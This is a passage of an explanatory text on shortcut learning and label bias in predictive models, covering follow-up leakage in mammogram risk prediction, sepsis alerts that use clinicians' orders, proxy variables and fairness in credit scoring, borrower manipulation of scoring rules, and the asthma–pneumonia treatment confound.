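When disease rates differ between hospitals, a developer can rebalance the training data. In a benchmark by Müller and Berens (2026), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, rebalancing worked best when combined with changes to the network. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut they call administrative-cutoff leakage in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*. Rebalancing is not enough to remove it, because the shortcut comes from how a study records outcomes.

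Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. It has mammograms from many years, but its record of who developed cancer stops on one fixed date. If D is the date of the mammogram and τ is the date when the record stops, then the longest possible follow-up is

A = τ − D

Take two mammograms, one from February 2014 and one from February 2019, and let the record stop in August 2020.

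| Mammogram | Possible follow-up | If doctors find cancer within that time and within five years | If they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 6.5 years | Counts as a cancer case | Counts as cancer-free at five years |
| February 2019 | 1.5 years | Counts as a cancer case | Unknown at five years, so left out |

The later mammogram can enter the five-year test only as a cancer case. If the woman stays healthy, her five-year outcome is not yet known, so the test excludes the mammogram. A model that recognises recent mammograms can therefore rate them all as high risk without ever being marked wrong.

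For example, imagine 1,000 mammograms from February 2014 and 6,000 from February 2019, with the same risk of cancer in both groups, 0.4% a year. Over five years, 20 of the earlier women develop cancer and 980 don't. Over eighteen months, 36 of the later women develop cancer, and the other 5,964 drop out of the test. If a model ranks patients only by date, it puts the 36 later cases above all 980 cancer-free women and ties the 20 earlier cases with them. Its AUC is

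(36 + 20 × 0.5) / 56 ≈ 0.82

The model has learned nothing about cancer, but it looks like a good predictor.

A model can estimate when an image was taken from the image alone, because hospitals replace their scanners and change their settings over the years, and these changes leave traces in the images. In the hip X-rays that Badgeley and colleagues studied, a network could estimate the year of the scan better than any other numerical quantity.

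A second difference between cases and healthy patients makes the leak worse. A cancer can enter the record as soon as doctors diagnose it, but a woman counts as cancer-free only up to her last documented check. If she had a mammogram in 2019 and hasn't been back, her documented follow-up is shorter than the possible eighteen months.

Xu and colleagues found both effects in 25,511 screening exams from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020, when their original record of outcomes also ended. Median documented follow-up was 1.3 years for the later exams and 4.5 years for the earlier ones. A network trained to estimate the year from the image had an AUC of 0.83.

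The researchers then extended the record of outcomes to August 2025, which gave every exam at least five years of possible follow-up. They trained two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one with the original outcomes and one with the extended ones. Neither network received the exam date as an input.

| Years ahead | Date alone, original outcomes | Network, original outcomes | Date alone, extended outcomes | Network, extended outcomes |
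|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the original outcomes, the network's AUC at five years was 0.86, while the exam date alone reached 0.96. Prediction usually gets harder at longer horizons, but here it seemed to get easier, because the share of exams without enough follow-up rose from 39% at two years to 86% at five. With the extended outcomes, the network's AUC was 0.68 at every horizon, and the exam date had almost no predictive value.

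The researchers replaced the outcomes for both training and testing, so we can't tell from the fall from 0.86 to 0.68 how much the first network had learned about cancer. But 0.68 is clearly the better estimate of how well a network of this type can predict for a new patient, whose mammogram is always recent.

#### A test for reliance on the date

To find out whether a trained model relies on the date, Xu and colleagues compare pairs of patients with the same recorded outcome. Both developed cancer or neither did, and their observed times (the time to diagnosis, or to the last check) are within a chosen tolerance of each other. The test measures how often the model gives the patient with the later exam the higher risk:

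concordance = P(later exam has higher predicted risk) + ½ P(tie)

One woman might have a mammogram in 2014, show no sign of cancer at her last check about a year later, and then stop attending. Another might have a mammogram in 2019 and also show no sign of cancer at her last check about a year later. A model that ignores the date should give the later exam the higher risk in about half of such pairs. This share, the concordance, was 0.56 to 0.58 for the network trained on the original outcomes, depending on the horizon, and 0.49 for the one trained on the extended outcomes.

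A value above 0.5 is only a warning, because cancer might really have become more common or doctors better at finding it. The developer also needs to check for such trends and count how many patients lack enough follow-up.

#### A simulation with no risk signal

Simulated data can rule out real trends. One simulation generated 10,000 records from 2018 to 2025, with outcomes recorded until 2026. Every simulated patient had the same risk at all times, so no input could help predict who would become ill. But some inputs revealed the date, and 57% of the records were too recent for five years of follow-up.

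When the date was fully recoverable, a survival model that divides time into intervals had a five-year AUC of 0.73, although the true value was 0.5, or chance. A standard Cox model, which doesn't divide time this way, stayed near chance. But when healthy patients with recent records also had shorter documented follow-up, as in the mammogram data, both models exceeded 0.8. Choosing a different statistical model therefore doesn't reliably prevent this shortcut.

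Choosing a different score does not always solve the problem either. Harrell's C-index compares pairs of patients in which one is known to have become ill before the other became ill or reached the end of follow-up. It stayed near 0.5 in the simpler version of the simulation, but rose to about 0.61 when healthy patients had shorter documented follow-up.

A common statistical correction gives extra weight to some patients to make up for those whose outcomes are missing. In the simpler simulation, it reduced the AUC only from 0.73 to 0.70, because the data contained no recent patients with healthy five-year outcomes to give extra weight to. Extending the follow-up lowered the AUC to 0.50. Removing the recent patients also lowered it to 0.50, but only to 0.63 when documented follow-up was uneven.

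Xu and colleagues draw a simple rule from this. For an n-year prediction, a study needs at least n years of possible follow-up after its latest input:

τ − (latest D) ≥ n

If a hospital can't wait, it can drop the most recent exams or predict over a shorter period. The same rule applies outside medicine. The invented lender defines default over two years, and it would create the same leak if it added last year's borrowers who had already defaulted to its data before the rest reached the two-year mark.

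### Sepsis alerts and doctors' orders

A sepsis alert should give staff time to act before a patient becomes dangerously ill. But doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets its formal definition, and order blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs are short of oxygen. A model that uses those orders as inputs can predict sepsis from the doctor's suspicion.

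Suppose a doctor examines a confused patient at 2:10 p.m., suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:20 a sepsis prediction model recalculates the patient's risk with the new orders included, and the score crosses the alert threshold. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:55. An evaluation that compares the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met would credit the model with 35 minutes' warning, but the doctor had acted ten minutes before the alert.

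The Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital alert that Raji and colleagues discuss, could use clinicians' response to sepsis as a shortcut for predicting it. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan obtained 0.63 when they used a definition closer to official ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

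Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the timing more closely in 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the relevant tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs.

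| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model did no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.53 for predictions made before the blood culture and 0.61 for those made before intravenous fluids. These results fit the same explanation, since doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and that order should therefore be the strongest sign of their opinion.

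Copying doctors doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, though. Less information of any kind is available earlier in a stay, and the typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the time of the first relevant one, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. The method also gives patients unequal time to reach a high score, because those with neither sepsis nor a relevant order had until discharge, while many sepsis patients had only a few hours before the first relevant order.

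To allow for the lack of early data, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have happened even if it hadn't relied on orders, and the rest is consistent with it using doctors' suspicions.

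Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and reported benefits for patients. Both can be right, because an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics might still prompt a nurse to give them sooner, even if it doesn't help anyone recognise sepsis.

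Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 between these two measures. This is strong evidence that the new version isn't just detecting orders doctors have already placed. For correctly flagged patients, the median time from the warning to the first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites.

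Epic achieved this improvement without removing every staff action from the model's inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medication administration and procedures among the second version's inputs. But Epic also trained that version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, used a more flexible type of model and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients. Epic made these changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

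False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the older version, compared with 95 using the new one.

The label also still depends on doctors. Under Wong and colleagues' definition, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having sepsis. If the model raised an alert for such a patient, the evaluation would record a false alarm, even though this patient most needed the alert. Alerts could also lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would create more recorded cases and make the model look more accurate. The share of patients with recorded sepsis didn't change significantly after the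 new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

### Test patterns in large record models

Larger models can use thousands of entries from a patient's history, so it is hard to separate biology from hospital routine by deleting a few inputs. The kidney-injury models of D'Amour and colleagues depended partly on the time of day and the choice of blood tests. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues that compared the results of laboratory tests with the timing of the orders. For 68% of the tests associated with patients' risk of death, the timing was more predictive than the result.

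A missing test result can also be informative. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a transformer neural network that predicts complications from sequences of blood tests. The data cover 39 substances, but a routine panel rarely measures them all. Staff test severely ill patients more often and order many tests because they already suspect a problem, so a model could predict a heart problem partly from whether a heart test was ordered.

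The developers first trained another network to fill in the missing values, so that every patient had a complete set of numbers. The filled-in values may still reveal which measurements were missing. For example, estimated values tend to vary less than real measurements, and a network could learn to tell them apart. The developers accept that the pattern of testing remains partly available to the model, and they ran control analyses to measure its contribution.

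Models trained on medical records can also suffer from administrative-cutoff leakage. A hospital's diagnostic codes, laboratory methods and documentation habits change over the years, so a snapshot of a patient's record can reveal when it was taken, just as a mammogram can. If the data run up to the present and the model predicts ten years ahead, most patients with recent snapshots can be included in the ten-year test only if they have already become ill.

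### When a doctor's order is a legitimate signal

A doctor's order is informative because it reflects an examination, a conversation and years of experience, much of which is never recorded. A hospital predicting how many intensive-care beds it will need tomorrow should use every antibiotic order it has. Even though the doctors already know which patients they are worried about, the orders give the person planning the beds information they would otherwise lack.

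The same order is of little use for warning the doctor who placed it, so a model meant to give that warning needs to predict sepsis from information available before the doctor becomes suspicious. Leaving orders out may lower performance only slightly. The comparison model that Kamran and colleagues trained without them scored 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 for the first version of Epic's model.

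A model can rely on a shortcut and still perform well at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the model might do well in tests at all of them. It could be adequate for finding old cases in an archive, but in an emergency department it might miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

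If breast cancer really becomes more common over time, a model that gives recent mammograms a higher risk is using genuine information. But it should not use the exam date as a sign of how long the hospital followed the patient. In a version of the simulation with a real increase in risk, the model still did somewhat better than chance after Xu and colleagues corrected the follow-up.

A legitimate signal can still mislead if the doctor counts it twice. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a hip fracture, and the model has already tripled its estimate of the odds because the X-ray carries traces of an urgent order after a fall. A doctor who knows about the fall, and thinks the model's estimate is based only on the bone, may triple the odds again, making the total increase ninefold. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the two sources as if they were independent. The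 combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on the X-rays and patient details together. That loss is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, so it would not show that the doctor's estimates were too high.

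## Signals that stand in for ability to repay in credit scoring

Lenders, like hospitals, can make correct predictions from details that have little to do with what they want to know. From an online loan application, a lender can see what type of device the applicant used, the hour they applied, and how well they spell. Some lenders also collect phone-use records, or ask applicants where they live and what they studied. The industry calls this alternative data because it goes beyond the usual records of income, debts and past repayments.

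Suppose a quarter of the hypothetical lender's borrowers applied on an expensive phone. Whichever phone they own, 5% of borrowers with savings default, compared with 15% of those without. But owners of expensive phones are twice as likely as other borrowers to have savings.

| Phone | Share with savings | Default rate, with savings | Default rate, without savings | Default rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
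| Expensive | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Cheap | 40% | 5% | 15% | 11% |

A model that uses the phone but has no information on savings predicts a risk of 11% for borrowers with cheap phones and 7% for the others. Both predictions are correct on average. But a borrower who has savings and a cheap phone gets a predicted risk of 11%, more than twice her real risk of 5%, because most people with cheap phones have no savings.

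### Digital footprints and phone records

In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied whether default can be predicted from the digital footprint, the information that people leave simply by visiting or registering on a website. They found that a few easily collected footprint variables predicted default about as well as a credit bureau score, which a specialist company calculates mainly from a person's borrowing history. An earlier version of the abstract, which mentions more than 250,000 observations, made the stronger claim that the footprint equalled or exceeded the information in the score. They also found that the footprint worked about as well for customers without a bureau score as for those with one.

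The footprint complemented the bureau score rather than duplicating it, but a lender can't learn from good predictions what the extra information is. It might be wealth, age, carefulness, or some passing circumstance like the television adverts. *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"* (Wang, 2019) found the evidence convincing, with minor concerns about how the sample was selected and what the results imply for longer loans. The second concern matters if the footprint reflects a passing circumstance, which may be a poor predictor of whether someone will still be paying in five years.

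Phone records became important in countries where many people have no credit history. Lending apps run in the background on a borrower's phone, collect data on calls, texts, movements and much else, and convert it into a score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. It also cites earlier research in which phone use predicted repayment.

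Their own data suggest that phone use may be a weak predictor of income. Among 1,539 phone owners in Kenya, ten measures of calls and texts together explained only 2.6% of the variation in monthly income. The researchers attribute this to the small, fairly similar group of users and the short observation period, so richer data might predict income better. Still, a lender can't assume that a phone-based score works by detecting income.

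### The argument over stable predictors

A lender could argue that the reason behind a prediction doesn't matter as long as the prediction stays accurate. Better predictions let it approve people it would otherwise refuse for lack of information. According to RegReport's *Digital footprints could augment credit bureau data, give fintech a leg up* (2018), Berg and colleagues similarly suggested that digital footprints could widen access to credit for some of the two billion working-age adults outside the formal financial system.

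The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* that conventional data are not neutral either. If employers discriminate against women, for example, a woman's income reflects that discrimination. A credit score that counts loan payments but not rent can also understate the reliability of people who have always paid their rent but never borrowed. Restricting lenders to conventional data would exclude people without credit histories, who in the US are disproportionately Black or Hispanic.

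Critics object that an alternative signal may stand in for membership of a legally protected group, or for wealth, so that poorer people pay more for credit because they are poor. Gillis discusses a model bill by Hurley and Adebayo that would prohibit credit scores from giving significant weight to data highly correlated with characteristics such as race, gender or age. Critics also object to judging people by others who resemble them, as happened to the borrower with savings and a cheap phone.

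Taken alone, that last objection would rule out every statistical prediction, because all of them judge people by others who resemble them. The cash-flow rule does this too, since most borrowers who ran short of money in at least three months went on to repay. But running short does describe the applicant's own finances. If she stops running short, she is probably better able to repay, whereas buying a more expensive phone would leave her with less money.

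The argument about access also has a weak point, because evidence that a signal leads to more approvals doesn't show that the new borrowers are better off. Gillis cites Abbye Atkinson, another legal scholar, who argues that borrowing only moves spending from the future to the present, so it helps people only if their income rises later. Gillis accepts that credit doesn't help everyone at every price, but thinks affordable credit can still help people build wealth.

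Some of this dispute is about facts that a lender could check. It could ask a few thousand applicants for permission to see their savings and compare default rates among people with the same savings but different phones. In the example above, the phone makes no difference, so it is only a stand-in for savings, and the lender should ask about savings instead. If the phone still predicted default, the lender could repeat the comparison among people of the same age, in other regions, and in years with different advertising. A signal that works only in one year is a shortcut in the strict sense, while one that stops predicting default among people of the same age was standing in for age.

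A signal could pass all these comparisons and still be objectionable. If neighbourhood predicts default because people in poor areas have fewer relatives who can lend them money in an emergency, it may keep doing so for decades. Accuracy tests can't decide whether a lender should charge people more for having poor relatives, because that depends on the lender's purpose and the law. The comparisons also cover only people who received loans from the lender.

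### Why deleting a sensitive feature is not enough

In 2019 a customer complained that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit. The bank replied that its algorithms were not given customers' gender. Gillis argues that this defence is inadequate, because a person's other data can reveal characteristics the lender left out.

Gillis used mortgage applications from Boston, which contain mostly traditional information about borrowers and loans. A model trained on the other variables could tell whether an applicant was above or below the median age with an AUC of 0.84, and could identify marital status with an AUC of 0.90. US law restricts lenders' use of both characteristics. If age helps to predict default, training can recover much of its effect from other variables without anyone specifying that it should.

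A lender might also delete the variables most closely related to the sensitive one. When Gillis removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the median predicted risks of White and non-White borrowers narrowed but did not close, because the remaining variables in combination still carried information about race. Gillis simulated the defaults because the data covered applications but not repayments, so the exercise illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the gap at a real lender. The results for age and marital status don't depend on the simulation.

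Leaving out race can even widen the gap between groups. This example, adapted from Gillis, uses invented numbers. Suppose two groups are each half high earners, who default at a rate of 5%, and half low earners, who default at 15%. The lender doesn't know anyone's earnings, only whether they went to college. In the majority group, which makes up 80% of applicants, all the high earners went and none of the low earners did. Colleges discriminated against the minority group, so only half of its high earners went.

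| | True average risk | Average prediction, without group | Average prediction, with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Minority | 10% | 11.8% | 10% |

A model that leaves out group membership assigns a risk of 14.1% to everyone who did not attend college. The correct figure for the minority group is 11.7%, because a third of its members who did not attend college are high earners. A model that includes group membership can treat not attending college as weaker evidence of low earnings for minority applicants. Gillis warns that including a sensitive feature doesn't always reduce disparities, and that its effect is hard to predict.

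Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models on 30,000 credit records from Taiwan to predict default without using gender. The models passed three common tests of fairness between men and women. The researchers then trained other models to predict gender from the remaining fields. The best AUC was 0.65, and the models did better with age and marital status than with financial data alone.

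Navya and colleagues' evidence supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that removing gender is a fundamentally flawed strategy and that the usual fairness tests are insufficient. An AUC of 0.65 is closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, so some information about gender remains, but much less than Gillis found about age and marital status in the Boston data. The result shows that the information was available, but not that the default models used it to anyone's disadvantage. In one of the three fairness tests, the difference between the models' error rates for men and women was close to zero. But similar error rates don't guarantee that predicted risks match actual default rates in each group, which has to be checked separately.

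### An audit of a US online lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, using data from a large US platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The data included all the risk variables the platform used, both traditional and alternative. The platform left race and gender out of its model, as the law requires, so for the audit it estimated race from surnames and locations, and gender from first names.

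Coots and colleagues compared the groups by profit instead of default because default rates can mislead even when a lender treats everyone alike. A lender might predict risk perfectly and approve everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most of the approved women have a risk near 3% and most of the approved men near 8%, the men will default more often, though the lender held both to the same standard. A lender that sets a separate interest rate for each borrower, however, can charge enough to cover the expected losses on each loan. If its predictions are right, loans to men and women should then earn about the same return, so a higher return on one group's loans means the lender charged that group too much for its risk.

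Unlike Dobbie and colleagues, who studied approvals and so had to look for borderline applicants, Coots and colleagues could use averages because they studied prices, which a lender sets for everyone it approves. They measured the annualised internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments, adjusted for their timing, are worth what the lender paid out. A loan of $1,000 that brings back $1,083 after a year has a return of 8.3%.

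Across 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore paid less for credit than others did, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues found that the platform's return targets did not explain these differences. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more, but they earned less. The same pattern remained when the researchers estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, which suggests that it did not arise because Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers.

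The most likely explanation is that the platform's model was poorly calibrated for some groups. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same variables. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates are consistent with this explanation, since among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

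Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected its calibration for every group. But its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who judged the models by AUC would have had almost no reason to prefer the corrected one. Using the corrected model would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues include these figures only as an illustration, since US law forbids lenders to use such a model.

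This is strong evidence that a model can misprice groups even without information on group membership. It is weaker evidence that anyone benefited, because profit doesn't measure borrowers' welfare, here or at the British lender. The audit covers a single platform, relies on estimated race and gender, and tests prices but not refusals. It also doesn't show why the model was wrong. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that some groups can get less help from family and friends in a bad month, which the permitted variables may not capture.

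### When borrowers learn the rule

All these results describe borrowers who behave as they would have without the model. But borrowers can easily change the hour at which they apply. If a lender charges night applicants more and borrowers find out, they can apply in the morning instead, which does not affect their ability to repay.

The rule predicts a 25% risk for night applicants, who were a fifth of past borrowers, and 6.25% for the rest. The table shows the results of applying the unchanged rule to 100,000 new borrowers who are otherwise the same.

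| Night applicants who wait until morning | Default rate, night | Default rate, day | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.25% | 0.084 |
| A random half | 25% | 8.3% | 0.088 |
| All | No applicants | 10% | 0.091 |
| All 5,000 future defaulters and 5,000 others | 0% | 11.1% | 0.097 |

If everyone waits, the rule does slightly worse than predicting 10% for every borrower, which has a loss of 0.090. It does worst when the people in the most trouble are the most eager to avoid the higher price, because the remaining night applicants are then the safest borrowers and the lender charges them the most.

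Retraining the model may not solve the problem. If everybody applies by day, the hour of application doesn't help the new model predict repayment. Borrowers in trouble can then go back to applying at night, the old pattern returns, and the next model uses it again. Björkegren and colleagues found a similar cycle in a simulation, where retraining alternately gave an easily changed feature a high weight and a low one. Each new model did well on its training data but badly once people responded to it.

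Keeping a scoring rule secret helps only until somebody works it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who spent months studying a phone-based lender, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 from it in one day and disappeared.

#### Predicting the response

Björkegren and colleagues proposed to train the model on how people will behave once the rule is in use. Suppose a person normally sends x₀ texts a week, and a scoring rule is worth β cents to them for each text. Sending a different number, x, takes effort, which the researchers assume costs ½c(x − x₀)². The person does best by sending

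x = x₀ + β/c

The number c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. In the experiment, it was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A reward of half a cent per text or call would therefore produce about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call.

If everyone sent exactly 14 extra texts, the lender could subtract 14 from each total and lose no information. But people differ in their ability to game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and the lender can't tell which texts are extra. An ordinary model with a single feature chooses β and a constant, α, to minimize an average that depends on the true value, y. The robust model uses a different average.

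E[(y − α − βx₀)²]

E[(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²]

In the second formula, c varies between people. A feature that is easy to fake usually gets a smaller weight, but it may not if the people who fake it are mostly the ones the lender wants, because the faking then helps identify them.

#### The experiment in Kenya

The researchers tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, using an app that recorded phone use and set weekly challenges. In the early weeks, some participants got a flat payment whatever they did, and others got a small reward for each call, text or other action. The researchers used these weeks to measure people's normal behaviour and how readily they changed it. Later challenges offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner.

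For these challenges, the researchers randomly assigned an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed its exact weights with a calculator to work out the payment. The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts, and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls and cut the penalty for outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters. It also replaced the reward for incoming texts with a small penalty for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

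The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. A disclosed rule designed to withstand manipulation had an error only 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule had when kept secret, which is less than half the increase.

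For income alone, the disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the ordinary one $3.68, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall result was clearer, but it includes characteristics less like creditworthiness, such as how many texts a participant had sent in the first week. Financial regulations also prevented the researchers from making real loans. Participants who fooled the app received cash and owed nothing, so the experiment can't show how borrowers would behave if fooling it left them in debt. It does show that ordinary phone users respond when they can see the rule, and that a lender can partly predict how.

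Lenders shouldn't try to prevent everything borrowers do to raise their scores. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that an exam can lead students to learn the subject. Similarly, a borrower who wants a better cash-flow score might build up savings, which would make her more likely to repay. She could also game the score by borrowing from a friend to keep her balance up before applying. But doing that for months takes far more effort than waiting until morning to apply, which could be enough to improve a score based on time of day.

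### Legal limits on credit models

A lender can't always keep its rule secret. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. If the hypothetical lender refused someone because she applied at 2 a.m., it would have to tell her, and she could reapply at 9 a.m. In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

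US law also forbids lenders from basing decisions on characteristics such as race or gender, a practice called disparate treatment. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have also prohibited practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them by creditworthiness. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, the higher prices that women paid on the platform might be unlawful. In April 2025, however, an executive order directed federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact.

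The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Gillis thinks regulators should spend less effort deciding which inputs to allow and more testing results. They would run a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers, check whether similar people get similar prices, and compare the price gaps between groups with those under the lender's previous method. This could reveal a gap that comes from a combination of harmless-looking variables. It might not catch the hour-of-application rule, which could raise prices equally for every group and still fail as soon as the adverts stopped.

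## Outcomes shaped by earlier decisions

A borrower can change a feature by applying in the morning instead of at night. Lenders and doctors can change the labels, because each label records what happened after they acted. Past borrowers repaid or defaulted under the terms the lender offered, and past patients recovered or died after the treatment their doctors chose.

An ordinary model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y for people with features X, given the decisions that such people received in the past. The decision-maker needs P(Y | X, action a), the probability if everyone with those features received action a. If past decision-makers relied only on X, then

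P(Y | X) = Σ P(a | X) × P(Y | X, action a)

where P(a | X) is how often they chose action a for such people, and Σ adds up the terms for all the actions. A new policy can therefore change P(Y | X) even if every patient is exactly as ill as before.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. A third method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

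Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than those without asthma, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

| Patients | Past care | Deaths under past care | Deaths if treated at home | Deaths if sent to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 25% | 5% |
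| 9,000 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 11% | 15% | 4% |

A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. Both predictions are correct, and a held-out test would confirm them. If the hospital sends home the 1,000 patients with the lowest predicted risk, who are the patients with asthma, deaths among them rise from 50 to 250. Sending home 1,000 of the other patients instead would raise deaths among them only from 110 to 150.

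The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on real patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

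Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma pattern was easy to see. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

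A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it implies that asthma adds no risk, which is still wrong for a patient at home. To redraw it, the doctor has to estimate the added risk from medical knowledge, because no patient with asthma stayed at home in the invented example. Even if a few had, their doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases, so their death rate would understate the risk for other patients with asthma. Retraining without the asthma column may not help, since wheezing could serve as a proxy for asthma.

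### Target specification bias

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses the asthma case to define target specification bias, a mismatch between the variable decision-makers want to predict and the one the labels record. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under unequal care.

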